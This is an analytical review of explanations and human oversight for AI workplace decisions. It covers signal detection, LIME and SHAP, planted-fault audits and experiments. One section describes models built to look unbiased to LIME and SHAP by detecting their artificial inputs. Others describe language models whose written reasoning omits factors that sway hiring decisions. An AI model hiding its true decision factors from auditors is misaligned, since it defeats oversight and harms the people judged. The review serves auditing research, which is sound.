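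Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that workers need evidence of wrongdoing more than they need explanations. Behm was qualified for the several low-skill service jobs he applied for in 2012 and 2013, but every employer turned him down. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not recognise a red score as evidence of anything. They would also need to know why the employer thinks the test predicts good work, so that they could dispute that reasoning.

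Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to explain and justify their general rules, and to provide free experts who can help people use this information. She does not think they usually owe people a detailed account of each decision. In Australia, a welfare system estimated people's fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned money in periods when they had little or no work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without knowing how the system processed their own case. Publishing the warehouse's rule would not reveal the scanner fault, but a free expert might find it if several workers with the same scanner model asked for help.

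Two replies question whether all this amounts to a right. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. How rare they are is an empirical question that court files cannot answer. Cordasco and Véliz (2026), writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that explanations useful for self-advocacy must be both true and open to an independent check. They think meeting both requirements makes decisions less accurate when the criteria for a good decision have to be discovered along the way. Choosing a new warehouse manager is probably such a decision, while counting late arrivals is not. Cordasco and Véliz still think that fairness, legality or trust can justify detailed explanations in particular cases.

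### Persuasion without a means of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a reviewer's decision only as far as it helps her check whether the recommendation is correct. The paper uses a maze as an example. An AI system says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the reviewer has to solve the maze herself or trust the answer. If the system draws the path, she can follow it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall.

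Most explanations do not work like this. In another of their examples, a system classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words that influenced it most, such as praise for the special effects. The review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights may accurately show what the system did, but a reader who looks only at them will agree with the wrong answer.

Fok and Weld call this problem "plausible but wrong", and the warehouse's "+18" for idle time is an example. The opposite problem is a correct recommendation with a bad reason. If a system recommends a strong applicant because of her hobby, the recruiter may reject her. Even if he avoids that mistake, he has to assess her from scratch, so the recommendation saves him no time.

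They support the theory with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed checking in five of these, which were also the only five in which the human and AI together clearly did better than either alone. The match is striking, but they already knew the studies' results when they made these judgements.

Whether a reviewer can check a recommendation depends heavily on the type of decision. If a system rejects an applicant for lacking a forklift licence, the recruiter can ask to see the licence. If it predicts that she will leave within a year, no explanation can confirm the prediction today, because whether she leaves depends partly on events that have not happened.

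Comparisons are harder to check than single facts. In a variation on the maze, the system has to say which of three exits is nearest. A path to one exit proves that someone can reach it, but not that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld expect the explanation to help only if it shows the shortest path to all three. By the same logic, a list of the recommended candidate's strengths cannot show a recruiter that she is the best one, because he would need comparable information about the others.

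Some checks also settle the question only if they come out one way. In the maze, a path that crosses a wall does not prove that no valid path exists. If the warehouse's packing records show that the worker packed three orders during her "idle" minutes, the score is wrong. If they show no work in those minutes, she may have been idle or doing work that the records don't cover.

Fok and Weld also think that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision, since even an invented explanation is useful if it helps the reviewer check the answer. This seems right when an error means a wrong answer, but it is less convincing for discrimination. A recruiter can verify that an applicant lacks a required qualification without ever learning that the system rejected her because of her postcode.

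### Ordinary explanations for unusual cases

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) argues that explanation tools typically clarify how a system makes routine decisions but may not expose its limits in exceptional cases, where human oversight matters most. For example, a minute without a scan probably is an idle minute on an ordinary day, but the explanation looks the same on a day when the scanner fails.

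This objection is weaker against explanations that state a system's limits. A message such as "this scanner lost its connection four times today" describes the unusual condition that the supervisor needs to know about. The EDPS still recommends that systems give a clear rationale for their outputs, along with confidence scores. But the software can report only the scanner faults that someone anticipated, and no designer will anticipate every fault.

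Explanations may also protect a bad system from scrutiny. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded from the evidence that people cannot provide the oversight expected of them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) discusses the related criticism that oversight may merely legitimise imperfect systems. The EDPS warns that a coherent explanation can also make a flawed or biased model look legitimate.

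This could happen in a workplace without anyone intending it. Workers complain about the scores, the employer replies that a trained supervisor reads the reasons for each one, and nobody tests the formula. The harm would then include all the scores that nobody examined, and an experiment on individual decisions would not detect that harm. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green's approach calls for evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to. An explanation that passed such a test would be hard to dismiss as mere cover.

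Buijsman wants explanations that make checking easier, and Fok and Weld think only such explanations help. They disagree more about how often anyone can provide them. To get round this, Buijsman suggests avoiding systems whose output is nearly the final decision and using AI in roles where the person can explain the decision without referring to the AI. For instance, a system could retrieve the packing records for the supervisor instead of recommending a warning.

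### Separating skill from reluctance

Reviewers may miss errors because they cannot recognise them or because they are reluctant to override the system. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to separate the two. *Sensitivity* is how well people can detect errors. *Response bias* is how readily they report an error, given the same evidence.

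In this model, each recommendation makes the supervisor suspicious to some degree, and he overrides it if his suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average, but some of them look fine and some right ones look odd. Sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong recommendations and for right ones, and bias depends on where he sets the threshold.

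Researchers can estimate both from two proportions. H is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, and F is the share of right outputs that they override. The standard formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where d′ is sensitivity and c, the criterion, is the position of the threshold. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.10) = −1.28. If d′ is 0, reviewers override right and wrong outputs equally often. If c is 0, the threshold is halfway between the two averages, and the more reluctant reviewers are to override, the higher c is. The formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs.

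In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations on whether to issue a warning, and 50 are wrong. In this example, every override reverses the recommendation, so it corrects a wrong one but spoils a right one. Without explanations, reviewers override half of the wrong recommendations (H = 0.50) and a tenth of the right ones (F = 0.10). They correct 25 errors, miss 25 and spoil 95 of the 950 right recommendations. That leaves 880 right decisions, made up of the 25 corrected errors and the 855 right recommendations that reviewers accepted. The table compares this with three other cases.

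| Reviewers | H | F | Errors missed | Right outputs overridden | Final decisions right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | Undefined | Undefined |
| No explanations | 0.50 | 0.10 | 25 | 95 | 88.0% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Persuasive explanations | 0.30 | 0.04 | 35 | 38 | 92.7% | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| Checkable explanations | 0.70 | 0.04 | 15 | 38 | 94.7% | 2.28 | 0.61 |

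The persuasive explanations raise the share of right decisions from 88.0% to 92.7%, but reviewers miss 35 errors instead of 25. Accuracy rises because right recommendations are so much more common than wrong ones that 57 fewer mistaken overrides outweigh ten more missed errors. An employer who measured only accuracy would call the explanations a success. Accuracy does not measure risk, however, and the reviewer with the highest accuracy in the table is the one who approves everything without reading it.

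Sensitivity (d′) hardly changes, from 1.28 to 1.23, but the criterion rises from 0.64 to 1.14. If only the criterion had changed, the hit rate H would still have fallen to 0.31. So almost all the extra missed errors come from greater reluctance to override, as one would expect if the explanations had persuaded people without helping them to check.

Reluctance to override is reasonable when errors are rare and mostly harmless, because it then makes sense to override only the most suspicious outputs. Suppose one missed error does as much harm as M mistaken overrides. The persuasive explanations add ten missed errors and prevent 57 mistaken overrides, so they do more harm than good only if M is greater than 5.7. M might be lower than that for a mistaken warning that the employer can easily withdraw, but it is almost certainly higher when a fatigue monitor wrongly clears a press operator for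 another shift.

Checkable explanations are better than persuasive ones whatever M is, because they cut missed errors by more than half without adding mistaken overrides. Even so, accuracy is slightly lower than if reviewers had accepted everything.

Signal detection requires someone to decide what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and note that researchers must then choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a system rejects every applicant with a career gap. A recruiter who accepts those rejections has missed no errors if fairness means applying one rule to everybody, but she may have missed many if it means not disadvantaging mothers without good reason.

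A single value of H can also cover different detection rates for different kinds of error. Reviewers with H = 0.50 might catch every error in the attendance records and none of the scanner faults. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the ability to detect relevant cues as a precondition for monitoring, and lists poor interfaces, too little time and lack of training among the obstacles. The warehouse supervisor is worse off, because his screen contains no cue to the fault.

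### What a reviewer needs besides information

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this effectively only under four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it.
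- *Self-control*: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull task may prevent.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

They regard the first three as sufficient for moral responsibility. So a supervisor who could not have known about the scanner fault is not morally responsible for missing it, even if the employer names him as the accountable person.

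According to Sterz and colleagues' overview of what helps and hinders oversight, making a system easier to understand improves only epistemic access. The other three conditions can go unmet even when the explanation is excellent. In Poland, advisers at public employment services could officially override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories. The EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia, staff who were supposed to review the automated welfare debts had targets that rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed the notices without a proper review.

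Intentions can also conflict within one job. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must both prevent unfair selection and invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people the system ranks lower, she cannot fully do both. They also warn that requiring a report on every override may discourage people from overriding, much as the recruiting director in Lee and colleagues' interviews described. In signal-detection terms, the requirement would raise c without changing d′.

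The invented example assumed that the reviewers had causal power. Suppose the reviewers without explanations still spot 25 of the 50 errors, but senior managers refuse 40% of all overrides, at random. Only 15 errors are corrected and 35 remain, the same number as with the persuasive explanations. A study that recorded only the reviewers' recommendations would not show the drop from 25 corrections to 15.

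A reviewer who sees the system's output first tends to notice evidence that supports it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that she could form her own opinion before seeing the output. For the supervisor, this would mean looking at the shift records before the score. This takes longer, and employers usually buy such software to save time.

### The cost of staying alert

When an AI system makes fewer errors, the remaining ones can cost more to find. Knowledge at Wharton, in a summary partly generated by AI, describes research on this problem by the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. When AI fails rarely and unpredictably, reviewers check outputs that are nearly always right, and employers must pay them much more to stay vigilant. An employer may then find it rational to adopt AI more slowly, to accept occasional failures and do without reviewers, or even to choose a less reliable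 system that keeps people engaged.

Part of the reason is that reviewers spend more time per error found when errors are rarer. If checking a recommendation takes five minutes, checking 1,000 takes 5,000 minutes. A reviewer who finds every error spends 100 minutes per error if there are 50, and 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, if there are five. Rarer errors also make it harder to tell whether anyone is checking. Suppose a supervisor approves everything and his employer audits 20 of his approvals. The audit has about a 36% chance of finding no errors if one recommendation in 20 is wrong, and about a 90% chance if one in 200 is wrong.

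This does not make the less reliable system safer. If it makes 50 errors and alert reviewers catch half, 25 remain, whereas a system that makes five errors leaves at most five even if nobody checks its output. The less reliable system could be safer only if the better system's rare errors were much more harmful, or if its reviewers introduced many errors of their own. The research is better read as a warning to employers who rely on human review to catch the last few errors without funding it.

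Checkable explanations would be most valuable here. If an explanation cut each check from five minutes to one, finding each of the five rare errors would take 200 minutes instead of 1,000. Knowledge at Wharton also reports that oversight costs less when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. A reliable list of the system's weak points may help them do that more than reasons for each output would.

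### Predictions that experiments could test

To compare these theories, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong, for instance because they planted the errors, and to report H and F separately. The theories then make different predictions:

- If Fok and Weld are right, an explanation will raise d′ only when it gives reviewers something they can check. Showing supervisors packing records should help them more than showing an attribution. A clear gain from attributions in a task that allows no checking would count against the theory.
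- If explanations mainly persuade, they will raise c, and even plausible reasons picked at random will make reviewers override less.
- If the EDPS is right, explanations will help less with unusual errors, such as scanner faults, than with errors of a familiar kind. Adding a warning about the system's limits should narrow the gap.
- If Vredenburgh's argument holds in practice, workers who receive the rule, its justification and expert help will overturn more wrong decisions than workers who receive only their result. Both groups need a working appeals procedure, or the test will measure the procedure's absence.
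- If all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions matter, the same explanation will correct more outcomes where managers accept overrides and do not penalise the people who make them.
- If vigilance is costly, H will fall as errors become rarer, and it will fall less when the explanation makes checking quick.

The last prediction is the hardest to test. A reviewer who sees 200 recommendations at an error rate of one in 200 will see one error on average, so researchers need a great many reviewers or a very long trial to estimate H. An experiment in which a quarter of the outputs are wrong needs far fewer reviewers or a much shorter trial, but its participants have good reason to stay alert.

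## Tests of explanation methods: does the explanation show the flaw?

A reviewer cannot use an explanation to find a fault in a model if the explanation contains no trace of it. Researchers can test for this without reviewers by planting a known fault in a model, confirming that the model relies on it, and checking whether the explanations show it. In the warehouse, they might train a model on altered records in which everybody who used scanner 7 received a warning. If changing only the scanner number then changes the model's recommendation, the fault is in place, and a good explanation should rank the scanner number near the top. The researchers also need to test the method on a second model without the fault, because a method that ranks the scanner number near the top for both models is not detecting the fault.

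### How LIME and SHAP calculate an attribution

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to work on any model without access to its internals. For one worker's warning, it works roughly like this:

1. The software makes many altered copies of her record, for instance with 29 idle minutes or 4 late arrivals.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records the score.
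3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from her real record and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. With σ = 10, a copy at distance 5 has a weight of 0.78, and one at distance 20 has a weight of 0.02.
4. It fits a simple weighted sum of a few inputs to the copies, so that the errors on the heavily weighted copies are small.
5. The coefficients of that sum are the explanation.

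For the warehouse formula, LIME would return 1.5 per idle minute and 4 per late arrival, if it works in those units. For a complicated model, LIME's sum is only an approximation, and Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful approximation if the model's output varies irregularly even among cases close to the one being explained.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from the average output and adds the worker's own inputs one at a time. The order matters when inputs interact. Suppose the warehouse adds 6 points for anyone with more than 30 idle minutes and at least 3 late arrivals, so the worker's recorded score rises from 70 to 76. SHAP normally averages over many workers' records, but to keep the arithmetic short, the table compares her with the average worker, who scores 44.

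| Order | Effect of idle time | Effect of lateness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle time first | +18 (44 to 62) | +14 (62 to 76) | +32 |
| Lateness first | +24 (52 to 76) | +8 (44 to 52) | +32 |
| Average, the SHAP value | +21 | +11 | +32 |

The general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where M is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that leaves out i, and f(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The sum covers every such set. With two inputs each fraction is ½, which gives the averages in the table. With 20 inputs there are over 500,000 sets for each input, so software usually takes shortcuts or estimates the result.

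Lundberg and Lee showed that only this formula meets three conditions. The numbers must add up to the output, an absent input must get zero, and an input's number must not fall when the model changes to rely on it more. All three concern faithfulness to the model, so an attribution can meet them even when the scanner is broken or the rule is unfair.

### Faults that explanations do reveal

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a case in which the explanation did show the flaw. A model that sorted messages from two online discussion groups, one on Christianity and one on atheism, classified 94% of test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. Anyone who reads the explanation can see that the word has nothing to do with religion,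 and a warning attributed to scanner 7 would look just as odd.

An explanation can also show that a model directly uses a protected trait. In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues built a model that classifies loans as good or bad risks. For one applicant, LIME listed young age and a low current-account balance as the main reasons for predicting a bad loan. An auditor should ask why the model uses age.

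But the explanation does not show how poor the model is. The model classified 148 of 200 test loans correctly, or 74%. Classifying every loan as good would have been correct for 165, or 82.5%, though it would have missed all 35 bad ones. Only 21 of the 59 loans the model classified as bad were actually bad. Damen and colleagues, who work for the consultancy Protiviti, rightly say that an explanation needs to be read alongside the model's performance.

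### Faults that nobody suspects

The word "Posting" was visible in the explanation and obviously irrelevant. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested harder cases with image models. In one task, a model estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and the researchers had added a hospital tag to the training images of the pre-puberty group. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag to other images switched its answer to pre-puberty more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

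The researchers then produced heat maps of the parts of each image that influenced the answer. When an image had the tag, the faulty model's map usually highlighted it. But an auditor who does not suspect the tag may look only at images without one, where the map cannot highlight it. The faulty model's maps for these images did differ from the sound model's, often considerably, but an auditor rarely has a sound version to compare. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed a blur deliberately added to the background.

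The maps also raised false alarms. In a dog-breed task, the researchers scored how closely each map matched one that highlighted only the tag. With the simplest method, the faulty model's maps scored 0.71 and the sound model's 0.76, so the maps could not show which model was using the tag.

The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people who had no warning about false cues, the median rating for faulty models was 4 without explanations and 3 with each of three explanation methods. With two of those methods, the median for sound models stayed at 4, so the explanations may have helped slightly, but a 3 is the middle of the scale and not a clear rejection. Among people who were warned, the median for faulty models fell to 2 only with a method that tests how far a model relies on a concept the user names.

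*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, stating in its subtitle that some methods may be effective even for unknown cues. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP and used only images, so their results probably apply better to a safety camera than to a performance score. Their advice to list the suspected cues first and then examine cases that contain them is still useful for both.

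### Models built to look innocent

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely by race or gender, then disguised this bias. LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial records, which often look unlike real ones. A model that detects the artificial records can give unbiased results on them while still discriminating against real people.

The researchers used data on criminal defendants, crime in American communities, and loans. For one defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 before the disguise. Afterward, it gave race 0 and a meaningless decoy input 0.42. With one decoy, LIME ranked the decoy first in every test case in both crime datasets, and ranked a harmless loan input first in 91% of the loan cases. SHAP missed the true reason in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. SHAP did better against two decoys, which displaced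 race from first place in only 67% of cases in one crime dataset and 71% in the other. The models disguised against SHAP also matched the original biased decisions in only 75% to 91% of cases.

Yet a simple count of decisions by race or gender would have been enough to detect this discrimination, without any explanation. The original models gave one outcome to everyone in one group and the opposite outcome to everyone else.

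The experiment shows that such a disguise is possible, but it gives no evidence that any vendor uses one. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but an employer who accepts a vendor's attributions without an independent test is still relying on the vendor's honesty.

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue more broadly that *post-hoc* methods, which explain a finished model from outside, can never certify that its reasoning is fair. This seems right, but these methods can still expose some unfairness, as when LIME's explanation included the loan applicant's age.

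Popoola and Sheppard also show why equal outcomes are not enough. In their hypothetical example, two loan applicants differ only in their protected group, and both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt. Popoola and Sheppard therefore want people who are alike in every relevant respect to have the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group. In the warehouse, an auditor could compare men and women who all have 32 idle minutes and 3 late arrivals. If idle time adds 18 points for the men and 24 for the women, the model treats the same conduct differently, even if everybody is over the threshold. Popoola and Sheppard also ask whether every group can understand and use explanations equally well, which no existing metric measures.

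### Different explanations of the same output

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. In a separate study, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

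Two methods can disagree even if neither is wrong. For the original warehouse formula, LIME ranks lateness (4) above idle time (1.5), while SHAP ranks idle time (18) above lateness (8). LIME's numbers measure how much one more late arrival or one more idle minute would add to the formula's result, while SHAP's numbers measure how much each input contributed to the gap between this worker and the average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defends the methods by arguing that disagreement is informative only if they are meant to compute the same quantity. That is a fair reply to a data scientist, but a worker who receives a ranking without being told what it measures could still draw the wrong conclusion.

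The choice of model also affects the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) applied SHAP to pairs of models that made identical yes-or-no predictions, in 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of pairs, the rankings of the inputs had a correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rankings from models built from decision trees mostly agreed with one another, but agreed much less with rankings from linear models, which cannot represent interactions such as the warehouse's 6 extra points.

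This single-author preprint calls the result an "explanation lottery", but both explanations in a pair may be faithful, because two models can issue the same warnings for different reasons and SHAP should then report different reasons. This is still a problem for the worker. If her employer had bought another product that issued exactly the same warnings, the explanation might have pointed to a different change for her to make.

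The format of the data can change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested what happens when a continuous input is sorted into bands, as when a warehouse records "30 to 40 idle minutes" instead of 32. In some set-ups, SHAP attributions changed greatly in up to 94% of cases, although the predicted class stayed the same. Banding changed SHAP's explanations more than LIME's, but SHAP's results for a given case varied less. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also found SHAP more stable than LIME, in a fairness audit based on explanations.

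### Idle minutes that stand in for a disability

Now suppose the scanner works, but the warehouse worker needs 15 minutes of medical breaks per shift because of a disability. The scanner counts these breaks as idle time, so they make up 15 of her 32 idle minutes. A colleague without a disability also has 32 idle minutes, none of them for medical breaks. Both workers were late three times.

Both workers get the same score of 70, the same warning and the same explanation of +18 for idle time and +8 for lateness. A faithful attribution under the original formula must be the same for both, because their recorded inputs are identical. Disability is not an input, so it cannot appear in the list of reasons. Idle time appears, but a reviewer may well pass over it because it looks like an ordinary thing for a warehouse to measure.

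The counterfactual is no better, because to get down to 25 idle minutes without giving up her medical breaks, she would have to cut her other idle time to 10 minutes, half the average worker's total. If the warehouse didn't count those breaks as idle time, her score would be 10 + 25.5 + 12 = 47.5 and she would get no warning.

### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model that screens CVs can write out its reasoning before it decides, but this text, called its *chain of thought*, may leave out something that influenced the decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview candidates whose CVs differed only in details that signalled race or gender. The instructions always told the models not to discriminate, which kept bias low in simple tests. When the researchers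 added realistic details, such as a description of the employer's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning still gave neutral justifications.

Removing names did not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised CVs, using two historically Black colleges and two mostly white ones of broadly similar standing. The models' decisions shifted with the college. The researchers acknowledge that colleges signal more than race, but the effect shrank when they suppressed the models' internal representation of race. Across the tests, this kind of intervention cut the differences to below 2.5 points. It requires access to the model's internals, which an employer using a commercial service usually doesn't have.

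*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such hidden influences, including ones nobody had listed in advance. One language model reads a few inputs and suggests factors that might affect decisions. For each factor, the software makes two versions of each CV that differ in that factor and counts how often the screening model accepts one and rejects the other. The software reports a hidden bias if the decisions shift systematically in one direction and the screening model cites the factor in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

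In a test of seven models on 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, five models had hidden gender effects, all in favour of women, and five had hidden race effects, all in favour of candidates with Black-sounding names or affiliations. The effects were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points. In a similar test on loans, one model described an applicant's debt as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. The two versions differed only in a sentence about religion.

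The researchers also planted biases to test the audit. It found 34 of the 40 biases that a model was instructed to keep out of its reasoning, and correctly did not flag any of the 40 that the model stated openly. But the audit can find only influences that the first language model suggests. The hiring test also covered only software-engineering jobs, and the direction of a bias could be different for nurses or warehouse staff.

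Models vary in how often they mention a given factor. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of responses, and GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. More mentions do not necessarily mean more honesty, because the audit also counts a statement that race is irrelevant as a mention. A model could write that it is ignoring the candidate's background and still be influenced by it, and the audit would not list this as a hidden bias.

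It is unclear whether training models to reason at length makes their stated reasons more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, but that study tested only one kind of hint. Arcuschin and colleagues compared one reasoning model with a closely related ordinary one and found the same number of hidden biases in both. *Lie to Me* also cites work that distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is how well a reader can detect what matters from the written reasoning. A model can appear faithful and still omit a key factor, and monitorability differs sharply between families of models.

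Developers have also studied their own models' reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites OpenAI's work on using this reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and a 2026 paper whose title says that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour. That claim is compatible with the hiring results, because an explanation can predict most decisions and still omit an influence that changes one in thirty. An employer would need results for the model version in its recruitment tool, especially as most of the hiring results come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

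### Models simple enough to read

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable ones instead. According to Slack and colleagues, she objects that post-hoc explanations are not necessarily faithful to the model and show correlations rather than the original computation. Lundberg and Lee, who invented SHAP, agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Damen and colleagues list small rule-based, tree-based and linear models as examples of such models.

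Using a simple model would remove much of the trouble with disguised flaws and conflicting attributions, because people could read the model directly and see whether it used scanner numbers. Lundberg and Lee point out that complex models are often the most accurate on large datasets, so a simple model can be less accurate. An employer should at least measure the difference in accuracy before choosing a complex model.

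But the warehouse formula is already as simple as a model can be, and it still penalises medical breaks. To find the discrimination, someone has to know who takes the breaks. Slack and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that, with correlated inputs, even complete transparency may not reveal discrimination.

### Counting outcomes as well as reading explanations

Suppose the warehouse employs 200 people, of whom 40 have a disability, and issues 30 warnings in a month.

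| Group | Workers | Warnings | Selection rate for warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a disability | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| Without a disability | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| Everyone | 200 | 30 | 15% |

A *selection rate* is the share of a group that a system picks out, in this case for a warning. *Statistical parity*, one of the fairness criteria that Popoola and Sheppard describe, requires this rate to be the same for every group. Here, workers with a disability are 3.5 times as likely to get a warning. If warnings were unrelated to disability, this group would get 14 or more of the 30 warnings in fewer than one month in a thousand. An auditor could read all 30 explanations without discovering the gap, because they mention only idle time and lateness.

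Once she knows about the gap, the explanations become useful because they direct her to two inputs she can test. Suppose she removes medical breaks from the idle minutes, recalculates every score, and finds that only 5 of the 40 workers with a disability would still get a warning. Their rate falls to 12.5%, close to the 10% for everyone else. She could have learned who is affected from the selection rates alone, but she now also knows which input is responsible and what change would mostly close the gap.

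She still has to decide whether the original rule was justified, because a gap alone does not prove unlawful discrimination. Equal rates would not settle the question either, as Popoola and Sheppard's loan example shows.

For language models, she can change one detail of a CV and compare the decisions, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, but she should also test harmless changes, such as a new font. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models that retrieve and rank CVs can react about as strongly to non-demographic changes as to demographic ones. If a new font lowers a candidate's rank as much as a new name does, the system may be erratic rather than specifically biased. Erratic rankings can still harm applicants, but they need a different fix.

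Small workplaces are the hardest to audit this way. If only four workers have a disability and two of them get warnings, the difference from other workers' warning rate could easily be chance. The employer may not know who they are, because workers can have good reasons not to disclose a disability. The auditor may learn more there by asking people what they were doing when the scanner recorded them as idle.

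## Laboratory experiments: do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

A reviewer may overlook the flaw in a recommendation even when an explanation shows it, or may notice the flaw and accept the recommendation anyway. Laboratory experiments can measure how often this happens, because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong. In the standard design, one group decides alone, another sees an AI's recommendations, and a third sees the same recommendations with explanations. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the explanations.

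Researchers need to make this comparison separately for right and wrong recommendations, because overall accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors.

### The average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The comparison with people alone is probably more relevant to employers in Italy, who are not allowed to let software dismiss anyone by itself.

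The benefit of combining people and AI depended largely on which was better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a research team that used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to distrust the AI. If so, a supervisor who knows the work may handle a wrong score better than one who knows only the dashboard, with or without an explanation.

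Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to the results, and neither did showing its confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to put less effort into studying both. That seems premature for anyone interested in risk, because their analysis used overall performance, where more acceptance of right advice can offset more acceptance of wrong advice. It also covered very different tasks, and they say they had too few studies to detect whether, for instance, explanations work differently with different types of AI. Most later experiments that report right and wrong advice separately have found a problem that is not visible in the average.

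### Medical students who read the AI's reasons

The clearest figures come from *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studied 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a large teaching hospital in Wuhan. Each student read 15 cases from a bank of exam questions and had to choose the right drug from five options. The advice came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which was right on 73% of the questions. The students had been right on 62% of similar questions in an earlier test.

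For each case, students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, saw the AI's advice, and then divided the points again. Half the students saw only the recommendation. The other half also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning that went through the patient's blood values and explained why one drug was preferable. The payment rule rewarded honest estimates. The table gives the average probability that students assigned to the correct drug after seeing the advice.

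| Cases | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, all cases | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI right, student's first choice right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| AI right, student's first choice wrong | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| AI wrong, all cases | 14.3% | 9.4% |
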